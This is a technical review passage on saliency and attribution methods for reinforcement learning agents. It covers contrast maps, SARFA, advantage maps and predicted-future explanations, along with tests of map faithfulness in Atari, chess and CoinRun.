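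The object maps of Iyer and colleagues have this problem because they score objects by the chosen action's Q-value alone. Saulières reproduces one of their maps from Ms. Pac-Man for the action "move right". The player's character and the pills along the path to the right are salient, but the icon for a remaining life is not. Saulières takes this to mean that the agent focused on the character and the pills to choose its action.

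That may be correct, but the map can't establish it. The agent could still collect those pills later if it first moved left, so they may raise the Q-value of moving left almost as much. The network already computes both Q-values, so one could check by subtracting each pill's effect on Q(s,left) from its effect on Q(s,right).

### A driving example

Suppose an agent in a driving game can steer left, steer right or go straight. The table gives invented Q-values for these actions on the original frame and on four copies of it, each with a different region blurred.

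| Blurred region | Left | Right | Straight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| Near car | 10.2 | 10.2 | 10.4 |
| Distant car | 10.8 | 10.4 | 10.2 |
| Score display | 8.0 | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Kerb | 10.0 | 9.6 | 9.0 |

The agent steers left. If one takes V to be the largest Q-value, the four maps show the following changes:

| Blurred region | V | Q(left) | Left minus right | Left minus straight |
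|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near car | +0.4 | +0.2 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Distant car | +0.8 | +0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Score display | −2.0 | −2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kerb | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.4 |

The score display dominates the maps of V and Q(left), although blurring it wouldn't change the agent's preferences. The near car is the only region whose blurring would change the agent's action, yet it is the faintest of the three visible regions on the map of Q(left). If the map showed squared changes, the near car would be a hundredth as salient as the score display, and probably invisible.

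When the foil is steering right, only the near car is salient. When the foil is going straight on, the kerb is also salient, with the opposite sign. Hiding the kerb lowers the Q-value of going straight from 9.4 to 9.0. The visible kerb therefore counts slightly in favour of going straight, perhaps because it shows that the road has no bend, but the near car outweighs it.

Using unsquared changes, effective area, the measure of spread introduced earlier, is 2.5 regions for V, 1 for left minus right and 1.9 for left minus straight. All of these maps come from the same critic and frame, so a diffuse V map doesn't mean that everything the critic computes depends on most of the screen.

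The best action with a different effect from the chosen one would be a more useful foil than the second-best action. The second-best action is the obvious default because the agent came closest to taking it, but it may have practically the same effect as the chosen action. Seaquest, for example, has 18 actions, which combine directions with the fire button, and a contrast between "up" and "up and fire" explains little if the submarine can't fire at that moment.

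A foil that the agent would never take, such as driving into a wall, may produce a very clear map that has little to do with the real decision, so it is worth stating the foil and both Q-values alongside any contrast map.

### SARFA

A contrast map compares an action with one alternative, but an agent usually has many. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) proposes a single score, SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution), that takes all of them into account.

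Puri and colleagues open with a chess position in which White plays a bishop move that traps Black's rook and queen. Removing White's queen greatly lowers the value of the position, so the older methods mark that queen as salient, although it plays no part in the trap. Removing a certain black pawn makes a different bishop move better, which also changes the policy. Puri and colleagues think neither piece should be salient in an explanation of the move White played.

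For a chosen action â, and with s′ as the state after hiding a feature such as a chess piece or a patch of pixels, the calculation is:

1. Use the softmax function to turn the Q-values into shares, and find how much the chosen action's share falls:

   P(s,â) = exp Q(s,â) / Σ_a exp Q(s,a)

   Δp = P(s,â) − P(s′,â)

2. Leave out the chosen action and calculate the shares of the remaining ones:

   P_rem(s,a) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ_{b≠â} exp Q(s,b)

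3. Measure how much those shares have changed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if they are the same and grows as they move apart:

   D = Σ_{a≠â} P_rem(s′,a) ln [P_rem(s′,a) / P_rem(s,a)]

4. Convert D into a similarity K between 0 and 1, and take the harmonic mean of K and Δp:

   K = 1 / (1 + D)

   S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

The harmonic mean is low if either number is low. Δp is meant to remove features like the white queen, which affect all actions equally, and K is meant to remove features like the black pawn, which affect only the alternatives. In the driving example, the results are:

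| Blurred region | Δp | K | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near car | 0.14 | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| Distant car | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Score display | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Kerb | −0.04 | 0.98 | −0.08 |

Like the contrast maps, SARFA removes the distant car and the score display. But blurring the kerb *raises* the share of steering left from 0.45 to 0.49, which makes Δp negative. Puri and colleagues define saliency as lying between 0 and 1, but don't explain how to handle negative values of Δp. Setting such scores to zero would fit their definition but hide the kerb, while taking the absolute value of Δp would show it. Someone looking for evidence against the agent's choice would want to keep the sign.

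### Doubts about the relevance term

Whether the black pawn should be left out is debatable. The pawn makes the other bishop move worse, so it is part of why White prefers the move it played. A contrast map against that other move would correctly highlight the pawn. "Why this move?" can have a different answer from "why this move rather than that one?", and SARFA is meant to answer the first question.

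The formula also doesn't reliably do what Puri and colleagues want. Suppose the driving example includes a van on the right, and hiding it would raise the Q-value of steering right from 9.6 to 10.6 without affecting the other two actions. The van is like the pawn, so SARFA should give it a low score. But D is only 0.10, which makes K 0.91 and S 0.26, slightly higher than the near car's score.

The result also depends on the units of reward, because the softmax function responds to absolute differences between Q-values. Multiplying every reward by 10 changes nothing about which actions are best, but it changes the scores considerably:

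| Rewards multiplied by | SARFA score of near car | SARFA score of van |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.93 |

With the largest rewards, the relevance term mostly penalises the wrong object. Hiding the near car reverses the preference between steering right and going straight, so D is large and K falls to 0.40. Hiding the van only strengthens the existing preference for steering right, so K stays at 0.89.

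SARFA maps depend on the scale of the rewards. In a plain contrast map, multiplying the rewards by 10 multiplies every score by 10, so the proportions stay the same. SARFA's dependence on scale matters in chess, where programs can express the same evaluation in pawns or in hundredths of a pawn. Dividing the Q-values by a typical action gap before applying SARFA would be one remedy, but the map would still depend on the choice of divisor.

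### What SARFA explains in the Atari agents

For Breakout, Pong and Space Invaders, Puri and colleagues used Greydanus and colleagues' trained agents, frames and blurring method. The resulting maps highlight fewer regions than the originals, and Puri and colleagues consider them more precise. They state that SARFA needs only the agent's Q(s,a), but these A3C agents have no Q-values, and they don't say what they used instead.

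The logits are the most likely substitute. In that case, P(s,â) is the actor's probability of taking the chosen action, and the pictures are a new kind of *actor* map. They would not show the effect of explaining a difference in the critic's Q-values. The pictures could look sharper because the method concentrates on one action and removes the common shift in the logits, both of which are possible without SARFA.

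A later comparison by Zuo and colleagues was less favourable to SARFA. In the two Super Mario frames they show, SARFA highlighted areas that they consider unrelated to the action, while the method of Greydanus and colleagues highlighted almost the whole image. This is weak evidence too, because Zuo and colleagues were presenting a competing method and decided for themselves which regions were correct. Huber and colleagues included SARFA in a benchmark that doesn't depend on such judgements.

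### The chess experiments

The chess experiments are the best evidence for SARFA. Puri and colleagues asked 40 players to solve 15 puzzles with an average difficulty of 1800 on the Elo scale, the usual measure of playing strength. The players' own ratings were between 1600 and 2000. Each puzzle appeared either without a map or with one of three kinds of map:

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
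|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Method of Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Method of Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

If the four conditions were equally common, each had about 150 attempts, and the difference of 16 percentage points between SARFA and no map would be nearly three standard errors. That is fairly convincing, but the calculation assumes the attempts are independent, and the same players and puzzles appear repeatedly. Puri and colleagues also report no margin of error.

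The results for the older methods are harder to trust. The text describes the maps of Iyer and colleagues as "marginally better than showing no saliency maps", but in the table, players with those maps solved less than half as many puzzles as players without maps and took longer, so either the text or the table must be wrong. The improvements given for SARFA in the introduction, nearly 25% in accuracy and 31% in time compared with existing approaches, don't follow from the table either.

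There is also only one row for the method of Greydanus and colleagues, which produces separate maps for the actor and the critic, so the result can't show which map confused the players. The chess program, Stockfish, searches ahead and evaluates positions with hand-designed rules, so it had no actor or critic of the usual kind.

A map that helps someone solve a puzzle doesn't necessarily show accurately how the program chose its move. Highlighting the pieces involved in the solution would help players even if Stockfish had found the move in some other way.

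In a second test, three experts rated above 2200 marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles, each with a single correct move. Puri and colleagues took the majority view and measured how well each method ranked the marked pieces above the others. SARFA had an AUC of 0.92, higher than both older methods, so it scored a randomly chosen important piece above a randomly chosen unimportant one about 92% of the time. The harmonic mean also did better than Δp alone, K alone and three other ways of combining them, which suggests that K is useful in chess even though it does little in the driving example.

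Removing one random piece from each position, chosen from those that the experts or SARFA had rated unimportant, left the AUC at 0.92. That is reassuring, but the average could stay the same even if individual maps changed. Like the puzzle study, this test measures agreement with human chess players, whose reasons for a move may differ from what determines Stockfish's choice.

### Advantages as an average over foils

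Another way to avoid choosing a single foil is to map the advantage. Saulières lists a method by Yan (2023) that blurs regions of the frame and scores them by the advantage function. From the definitions of V and A,

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Σ_b π(b|s) Q(s,b) = Σ_b π(b|s) [Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)]

So the advantage is the average of the contrasts with every action, weighted by how often the policy takes each action. The state value cancels here as well. If the three driving actions were equally probable, blurring the near car would change the advantage of steering left by −0.4, blurring the kerb would change it by +0.13, and blurring the distant car or the score display wouldn't change it.

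The kerb is only a third as salient as when the foil is going straight, because it matters for just one of the three actions in the average. Using the average is a reasonable compromise when no particular alternative is of interest. But blurring a region can also change the weights in the average, and it's simplest to hold them at their original values so that the map shows only changes in the Q-values.

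Advantage maps work poorly when the agent nearly always takes the best action, because that action's advantage is then close to zero in every state. One can solve this by comparing the chosen action with an average over only the other actions, weighted either by their rescaled policy probabilities or equally.

### Contrasts between predicted futures

All the maps above mark parts of the current frame. They may show that a car matters, but not whether the agent expects to crash into it, overtake it or lose time behind it. Two methods from 2020 explain the difference between Q-values in terms of expected events instead.

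*Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (Lin, Lam and Fern, 2020) builds these expectations into the agent. A designer chooses features that people can understand, such as damage to a base or a safe landing. For each action, one network predicts how much of each feature will accumulate in the future. A second network, C, combines these predictions into a Q-value, so the Q-values depend on the frame only through the predictions.

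To explain why a beats b, Lin and colleagues apply integrated gradients to C, using the predictions for b as the baseline. Let x be the list of predicted features for a and y the list for b. Then

Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = Σᵢ θᵢ (xᵢ − yᵢ)

where θᵢ is the average gradient of C with respect to feature i on the straight path from y to x. This avoids the awkward choice of a black screen as the baseline, since the alternative action provides a meaningful one.

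For example, suppose C multiplies the expected time on the road by the expected speed. For steering left, the predicted time is 3 and the predicted speed is 1, so the Q-value is 3. For going straight, the predicted time is 1 and the predicted speed is 2, so the Q-value is 2. Along the path, the average gradients are 1.5 for time and 2 for speed, so time contributes 1.5 × 2 = +3 and speed contributes 2 × (−1) = −2. These add up to 1, the difference between the Q-values. The agent prefers to steer left because it expects to stay on the road for longer, despite going more slowly.

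When there are many features, Lin and colleagues show only the smallest set of positive contributions that outweighs all the negative ones. In this example, that set contains only time.

The explanations exposed some of the agents' mistakes. In Tug of War, a strategy game with two lanes, one agent faced a large attack in the bottom lane and had enough money to defend it, but added only one building there and lost. It preferred this action mainly because of the damage it expected to inflict in the top lane later. Lin and colleagues found that the agent had probably never lost to such an attack during training. In CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, another agent pushed the cart towards the nearby left edge because of the pole's angle. It responded correctly in the mirror-image situation on the right.

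Building in the features had little cost in performance. Over ten runs each in CartPole and a lunar landing game, the agents finished training about as well as ordinary DQN agents, and a Tug of War agent with 17 features won nearly every game against its training opponent. But someone has to choose the features before training, and the equation explains only the step from predictions to Q-values. It doesn't show which pixels led to the predictions, or whether the predictions are accurate. (Lin and colleagues checked accuracy separately by simulation, and the errors were small by the end of training.)

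Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, instead record which *states* the agent expects to visit. Alongside each Q-value, they learn a table H(s,a) with an entry for every possible state and action x, which gives the expected number of future visits to x, discounted in the same way as rewards. Each update to a Q-value has a matching update to H. If r(x) is the reward for x, then

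Q(s,a) = Σₓ H(s,a)[x] r(x)

and so

Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = Σₓ {H(s,a)[x] − H(s,b)[x]} r(x)

A state contributes nothing to the difference in Q-value if the agent expects to visit it equally often after either action. If the agent expects 0.9 visits to a refuelling stop after steering left and 0.2 after steering right, and each visit is worth 5 points, the stop contributes 3.5 points to the difference.

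Yau and colleagues drew such contrasts for an agent that drives a taxi around a small grid. In one state, the two best actions led to different but equally good routes, so the difference in Q-value was about zero even though the agent expected different things to happen. In another state, the second-best action would have left the taxi stuck where it was.

They also argue that one can't recover these expectations from Q-values after training. If two routes are each worth 2 points, a value of 2 at the starting point doesn't show which route the agent expects to take. Running the finished agent in a simulator would show what it does, but that can differ from what it learned to expect. In blackjack, an agent trained on a small, fixed set of past games overestimated how often it would go bust, so it stopped taking cards too early.

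H is guaranteed to match the Q-values exactly only when the agent stores its Q-values in a table and both H and the Q-values start at zero. For DQN agents, Yau and colleagues trained a separate network to estimate H, so an exact match is not guaranteed, and the resulting contrasts were fuzzier. The method also needs an entry for every state, which is feasible for the taxi game's 500 states but not for Atari screens, unless one groups the screens into a manageable number of situations.

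Neither method produces a saliency map, but they could improve the evidence on whether critics are forward-looking. A bright patch on a V map shows only that the value estimate depends on that part of the present frame. If an agent also predicted the damage to its base, a gradient map of that prediction would show which pixels it depends on, connecting part of the frame to a specific future event.

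### Small gaps and distant events

Subtracting two large, nearly equal numbers makes their errors matter more. Suppose each Q-value in the Seaquest example has an independent error of 0.015, or 0.1% of the state value. A perturbation score for the contrast involves four Q-values, so its typical error is 2 × 0.015 = 0.03, three quarters of the average gap. Errors that affect both actions equally cancel, but most errors may not be of this kind. Wang and colleagues point out that even a little training noise can change which action ranks best.

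The contrast map would still correctly show what the network's output depends on. But much of that dependence could be an accident of training, so an agent trained with a different random seed might give quite a different map. One can check this by making the same map for several agents, and by concentrating on frames where the Q-value gap is large compared with its variation between agents.

When the gap is tiny, explaining it may have little value. In one of Lin and colleagues' lunar landing examples, the main engine had a slightly higher Q-value than the right engine because of the distance from the target and the landing of the right leg. The researchers describe this reason as more arbitrary than the others.

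Contrast maps can also highlight features that predict distant rewards. Subtracting the Q-values cancels a future reward only if both actions affect it equally. If the agent can earn distant points only by steering left now, those points stay in the difference, and whatever predicts them can be salient. One of Puri and colleagues' chess maps shows this on a smaller scale. Stockfish sacrifices its queen, and SARFA highlights a rook and a bishop as well as the queen. The rook gives checkmate on the next move, while the bishop guards the king's escape square.

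Like other perturbation maps, SARFA does not capture the importance of empty space. Puri and colleagues note that an empty square or column is often important for a chess move, and suggest adding pieces to empty squares as a future extension.

A contrast map may therefore be more concentrated than a V map while still predicting rewards just as far ahead. One could test this on an ordinary DQN agent by computing both maps from the same blurred frames. If the contrast map has a much smaller effective area but its saliency predicts rewards just as far ahead, the V map is diffuse because of things that affect all actions alike. If the contrast map is just as diffuse, one would first need to check the size of the action gap, since noise spread across the frame would also make the map diffuse.

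## Testing what a map claims

A saliency map can look sensible and still misrepresent the network. Researchers can check a map by randomising the network's weights, by uncovering the frame in order of saliency, or by changing the game itself. It makes sense to run the tests in that order, because randomising takes little compute and can rule out a method altogether. Uncovering pixels tests whether a particular map ranks them correctly. Only a change to the game can test an explanation such as "the critic has learned to value tunnels".

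Huber and colleagues tested five perturbation methods by randomising weights and uncovering pixels. They used DQN agents in Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, with one agent and 1,000 states per game. The methods were the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, SARFA, occlusion, RISE and LIME. Occlusion moves a small black patch over the frame and records how the chosen action's Q-value changes. RISE hides parts of the frame in many random patterns and scores each pixel by the average output over the frames in which it was visible. LIME divides the frame into segments, hides random combinations of them and fits a simple model that predicts the output from the visible segments. A DQN has no actor, so all the results concern a critic.

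### Randomising the network

Researchers randomise the weights of the output layer, then also those of the layer before it, and so on back to the first layer, making a new map at each step. If a map reflects what the network learned, it should change considerably. Huber and colleagues measured each new map's similarity to the original by the rank order of the pixels, by local patterns and by edges. Pairs of purely random maps had average similarities below 0.04 on all three measures.

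Most of the methods passed. LIME's maps kept similar edges, but probably only because its segments have the same hard borders whatever the weights are. The blur method was the real exception. Its maps depended only weakly on the output layer's weights because its score covered all the actions instead of only the chosen one. Huber and colleagues think that such a score measures a general disturbance of the output layer.

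The effect of the number of outputs can be calculated if the random output weights are independent and come from the same normal distribution. For a given patch, the sum of squared changes over n outputs has an average proportional to ‖Δh‖², the squared size of the change in the last hidden layer, and a standard deviation of √(2/n) times that average. The standard deviation is 141% of the average with one output, 58% with six and 33% with eighteen. With many outputs, almost any random output layer therefore gives roughly the same map, which shows the size of Δh at each patch.

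Randomising the critic's weights should change a map of V more than randomising the actor's weights changes a map of all the logits, even if both maps are equally faithful, because V is a single output. A fair comparison would use one centred logit for the actor.

The chosen-action version differs from the original in more than the number of outputs. It also doesn't square the changes, so its scores keep their signs, and random weights can turn a positive score into a negative one. Huber and colleagues allowed for maps whose signs were all reversed, but not for maps with only some signs reversed. Part of the improvement may therefore come from keeping the signs. The benchmark doesn't include a map that uses one output and squares the change, as Greydanus and colleagues' map of V does.

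Passing this check doesn't show that a map is right, since a method that drew random noise would pass perfectly. A sound method can also fail the check in Atari games, where much of the screen is often black. A black patch on a black background changes nothing, so that region scores zero with any weights. It would be better to compare the maps only at patches that change some pixels.

In an agent with a shared trunk, randomising the actor's output layer is also a simple check for programming errors. V doesn't depend on that layer, so the critic's map should not change.

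### Uncovering pixels in order of saliency

The insertion test starts with a completely hidden frame and uncovers the most salient pixels first. Huber and colleagues uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the frame, and ran the network after each step. If the map ranks the pixels correctly, the output should rise quickly, so the area under the output curve should be large.

They scored each map on two outputs: the Q-value of the chosen action, as a measure of how good the state is, and the advantage of that action. They divided the Q-value by its value for the complete frame, which makes every curve end at 1, but left the advantage as it was. With black as the fill, the best average areas were as follows:

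| Game | Best on Q-value | Random maps | Best on advantage | Random maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | Occlusion, 3.08 | 0.53 | SARFA, 1.70 | 0.06 |
| Breakout | LIME, 7.48 | 2.13 | LIME, 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Frostbite | Occlusion, 5.65 | 0.51 | SARFA, 1.22 | 0.16 |
| Space Invaders | LIME, 1.11 | 0.56 | SARFA, 0.59 | 0.13 |

SARFA did best on the advantage in three of the four games but never on the Q-value. Huber and colleagues also report that none of the SARFA maps they looked at marked the score display as relevant, while maps from the other methods regularly did. This supports the idea that the display matters more to the value of a state than to the choice between actions.

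This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the output, because the methods also differ in other ways. A better test would be to map V and the advantage with the same method, then score both maps on both outputs. If each map did best on its own output, the difference between them would be real. The same test would work for an actor map and a critic map.

#### The effect of the fill

The choice of fill affected the results as much as the choice of method. These are the areas for the Q-value in Frostbite:

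| How the map was made | Test with black fill | Test with random fill |
|---|---|---|
| Black patches | 5.65 | 0.56 |
| Grey patches | 0.50 | 3.54 |
| Random map | 0.51 | 0.88 |

Each kind of patch did well with one fill but worse than a random map with the other. Testing with only one fill would have led to the wrong conclusion about one of the methods. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, random maps beat every method in the main comparison when the advantage was tested with random fill.

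Tuning also affected the comparison. Huber and colleagues chose each method's settings by their insertion scores on ten states and allowed at most three seconds to compute each map. This limit excluded the blur method's best setting, which scored 3.08 in tuning, while the best setting within the limit scored 0.94. The time limit therefore partly explains the blur method's poor results on black fill.

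#### Areas above 1

Some of the areas are surprisingly large. A curve that rises steadily from 0 to 1 has an area of 0.5, which is roughly what random maps scored on the Q-value in three of the games. An area of 3.08 means that partly hidden frames had, on average, about three times the Q-value of the complete frame. States with a small original Q-value may account for much of this, because dividing by a small number exaggerates any change. But the test also gives a map a higher score when its partly hidden frames make the state look better than it is.

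For example, suppose an empty frame has a value of 12, a coin adds 4 and an enemy subtracts 6, so the complete frame has a value of 10. An unsigned map ranks the enemy first because it has the larger effect. Adding the objects in that order takes the value from 12 to 6 to 10, with an average of 9.3. A signed map ranks the coin first, which takes the value from 12 to 16 to 10, with an average of 12.7. The signed map therefore scores better, even though the enemy affects the value more than the coin does.

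This puts the blur method at a disadvantage because squaring its scores removes their signs, which occlusion, RISE and LIME keep. For a critic, one could instead measure the distance from the original output. In the example, the average distance is 2.0 for the unsigned map and 2.7 for the signed one, so the better ranking gets the better result.

The distance would still come from frames that never occur in the game. Huber and colleagues found that their agents sometimes assigned a higher value to a completely hidden frame than to the original, so the starting point of the curve may mean very little.

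#### Measuring performance instead of the output

According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers commonly test explanations by removing the features marked as critical and measuring how much worse the agent plays. Removing the other features should make little difference. This works for an actor, and for a DQN, whose Q-values determine its actions. In an actor-critic agent, V has no effect on play, so a test of a V map has to measure the change in V instead.

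### Changing the game

Hiding pixels can show that a region matters, but people usually want to know what the region means to the agent. In all 46 claims that Atrey and colleagues collected, researchers treated salient regions as the agent's focus, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. In two of the three cases with further experimental support, researchers altered the game. For example, they added a pellet to test whether a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route. The agent ignored the pellet, which suggested that it had. In the third case, researchers ran more games of Seaquest and found that the agent mostly died of suffocation, as the maps had suggested. The claims about the value map in Enduro and the critic's target in Space Invaders had no such support.

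Atrey and colleagues recommend stating claims in a fixed form: a concept is salient, which implies that the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. Researchers can then change the game while preserving the concept and see whether the saliency follows the concept. Atrey and colleagues did this with agents trained with A2C, a close relative of A3C, using a version of the Atari games that lets experimenters move objects directly.

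#### The reflected tunnel

In one Breakout frame, the maps were bright around a tunnel in the bricks, which might suggest that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the saliency should move with the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues tested this by reflecting the wall from left to right, first alone and then with the ball and paddle. The saliency around the tunnel did not keep its pattern and intensity in either case. It also weakened when they shifted the wall left and strengthened when they shifted it right.

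Their picture shows the actor's map in blue and the critic's in red, but they don't report separately how each changed. The experiment is therefore evidence against a general claim that the agent aims at tunnels, but it doesn't show whether the critic had learned to value them.

It also doesn't show that the maps were wrong. An agent that always digs on the same side may have learned about a gap in that place, and an accurate map would then change when the gap moved. One could check this for the critic by comparing V in the two frames. If V is much lower after the reflection, the critic hasn't learned a general concept of a tunnel. If V is about the same, and filling in the tunnel lowers it equally in both frames, a map that marks only one tunnel is misleading.

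#### The Amidar score and enemies

The Amidar experiments described earlier showed that the score display affected what the agent did. Atrey and colleagues also compared the change in reward with the change in saliency over the first 1,000 time steps. The correlations ranged from −0.10 to 0.29 across three kinds of map, so saliency on the display poorly predicted how much harm altering it would do. They also set saliency to zero once the agent had died, which could create some correlation even if saliency and reward were otherwise unrelated.

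A weak correlation doesn't mean the display was unimportant. An output can be equally sensitive to the digits whether they show 50 or 500, even if one number leads to a fatal move and the other doesn't.

Atrey and colleagues then tested the impression that enemies near the player were more salient. With perturbation maps, distance and saliency were modestly correlated in ordinary play, at −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies. The paper's main text reports no correlation, but its appendix shows these values. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13. Distance alone had little effect, so something else that varies with distance in ordinary play probably caused the original pattern.

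The paper doesn't state whether the Amidar maps explain the actor or the critic. Its general description refers to changes in logits, which suggests the actor, but its object maps are based on a method that uses Q-values, which an A2C agent doesn't have. These results therefore can't establish anything about the difference between the two outputs.

Changing the game has its own weaknesses. Moving an enemy can also block an escape route, so the change in saliency may not be due to distance. And if the agent has a memory, as those of Greydanus and colleagues do, its memory of earlier frames may conflict with the altered frame.

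#### A fully known version of Atari

In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) present a tool that could make such experiments easier. They rebuilt the Atari console as two programs that exactly reproduce the memory and screen of a reference emulator in 64 games. One of the programs can run about three million steps per second on a single graphics processor, so replaying a game many times with and without an object would be fairly quick.

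Researchers can also use the programs to compute gradients through the console, for example from a pixel back to a byte of memory. Because the console's workings are completely known, they can check whether an attribution method finds the right cause. But a method that traces every pixel to the correct byte could still give a misleading map of a critic, since this check tests the method on the console and not on an agent. The computed gradients are also approximations where the console's logic has no gradients.

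### Editing the network

If the features a map highlights matter, removing them from the network should have predictable effects. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) tested this on a PPO agent that plays CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent is rewarded only for reaching the coin at the end, so V is roughly the probability that it will finish the level, with a small discount for time.

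"Understanding RL Vision" applied integrated gradients to the critic's value estimate, V, starting from the activations of the third convolutional layer instead of the pixels. The baseline was zero activation, so no black screen was needed. The paper then grouped the results into a few directions in the layer's activations, each of which tended to respond to one kind of object, such as coins, buzzsaws or enemies moving left. An object's contribution is positive if it raises V and negative if it lowers it.

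To make the agent blind to an object, they took the direction v for that object and multiplied the next layer's weights by

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

where I is the identity matrix. This removes the part of the activations that lies along v and leaves everything else unchanged. They ran each agent on 10,000 levels and counted the causes of failure:

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
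|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blind to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blind to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The edits had large effects on the intended failures and little effect on most others. However, failures from enemies moving right increased from 12 levels to 97, perhaps because enemies can change direction. These results are some of the strongest evidence that an attribution map identified something the network used.

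The map was incomplete, however. Making the buzzsaws invisible in the game caused far more failures than the edit did, so the network must have had other ways to detect them. Hilton and colleagues tried repeating the edit but couldn't get much beyond half the effect of making the buzzsaws invisible without harming the agent in other ways.

The results also test the actor more than the critic. Hilton and colleagues used the critic's output, V, to find the features, but they measured the effect of the edit by counting failures, which depend on the actor's choices. The edit could affect the actor because both outputs share every layer except the last. A direct test of the critic would compare V before and after the edit in frames with a buzzsaw. If the map is right, the buzzsaw should lower V much less after the edit.

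In this agent, then, features that contributed to the critic's estimate also mattered to the actor, so the two outputs are less likely to have depended on entirely different things. The critic's attribution was also fairly concentrated in one frame, where the ten strongest combinations of position and feature made up over 80% of the total contribution to V. But Hilton and colleagues picked that frame by hand, and the figure is for a hidden layer rather than pixels, so it can't settle the question.

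They also found two brief errors in V. It rose from 95% to 98% when a background shape beside a wall resembled a coin, and fell from 94% to 85% when the crouching player resembled a buzzsaw. In each case, attribution highlighted the misleading shape. Painting over the shape and checking whether V returned to normal would be an easy way to confirm that it caused the error.

These results may not apply to Atari, because Atari games vary much less than CoinRun and their critics may be harder to interpret in this way. When Hilton and colleagues trained an agent on only 100 CoinRun levels, V rose smoothly as the agent approached the end of a level, which suggests that the agent had memorised the time remaining. Many features responded to irrelevant background objects. Two researchers rated between 4% and 53% of the features as interpretable, compared with 70% to 96% for agents trained on 100,000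 levels, though these ratings were subjective.

### Following saliency over training

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* combines saliency maps with changes to the game, and repeats the maps throughout training. Its main method is layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides an output among the neurons that produced it and works backwards to the pixels. The relevance of neuron i is

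Rᵢ = Σⱼ (qᵢⱼ / Σₖ qₖⱼ) Rⱼ

where j runs over the neurons in the next layer, k runs over all the neurons that feed into j, and qᵢⱼ is the contribution of i to j. If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and receives contributions of 2 and 1, the two neurons behind it get 4 and 2. The total stays the same at every layer. For the Atari agents, the researchers counted only positive contributions.

As described earlier, the researchers tracked the share of saliency on each object in a fixed set of frames, so any change in that share must come from the network's weights. The measurements at the start of training show what an untrained network highlights, much as a test with fully randomised weights would. In a version of Pong with a ball twice as large, the ball already received much more relevance before training began, so only the change from that starting point can reflect learning.

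The researchers tested a prediction based on the DQN agents' greater saliency on the bricks in Breakout by changing the bricks' colour for ten agents per algorithm. The DQN agents lost nearly all of their reward at some points in training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Recolouring the score display and the wall above it, which received little saliency, had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

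This is good evidence about DQN's critic, because DQN chooses actions by their Q-values. It shows nothing about the A2C and PPO critics, because their value estimates could have been badly wrong for the recoloured bricks without affecting the reward. Recording V during the same test would have shown whether those critics depended on the bricks more than the actors did.

A second experiment used a game of Pong with two balls. Hitting the second ball earned the agent a reward in some versions and nothing in others. In 100 trials in which an agent could reach only one ball, it usually hit the one with more saliency, and swapping the colours made no difference. This supports the maps as a guide to what the actor will do, but again not as a guide to V.

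The researchers repeated their main Atari results with plain gradients, SmoothGrad and blurring. Each method showed the DQN agents relying on bricks, although SmoothGrad also gave the bricks more weight in the A2C and PPO agents. Huber and colleagues note that, in earlier tests on image classifiers, some propagation methods hardly depended on what the network had learned, so agreement between methods is useful here.

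### A test protocol

To test a claim about an actor or critic map, one could proceed as follows:

1. Write down which output the map explains and what result would refute the claim, before looking at more maps.
2. Make the same map for the network with its output layer randomised, and for one with all its layers randomised. Drop the method if the maps hardly change in regions where the perturbation alters the frame.
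3. Run the insertion test with at least two fills, such as black and random noise, and include random maps as a baseline. Score the actor's and critic's maps on both outputs.
4. Change the game and record the output that the map explains. For a critic, this is V, and for an actor, the action probabilities. Use the agent's reward only if the output affects its actions.
5. Repeat the test on several agents trained from different random seeds.

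For example, the claim might be that a Breakout critic depends on the tunnel and the actor doesn't. One could test this by filling in the tunnel while the ball is falling towards the paddle, and separately adding the same number of bricks elsewhere in the wall. If the claim is right, filling the tunnel will lower V more than adding the other bricks does, and the action probabilities will hardly change in either case.
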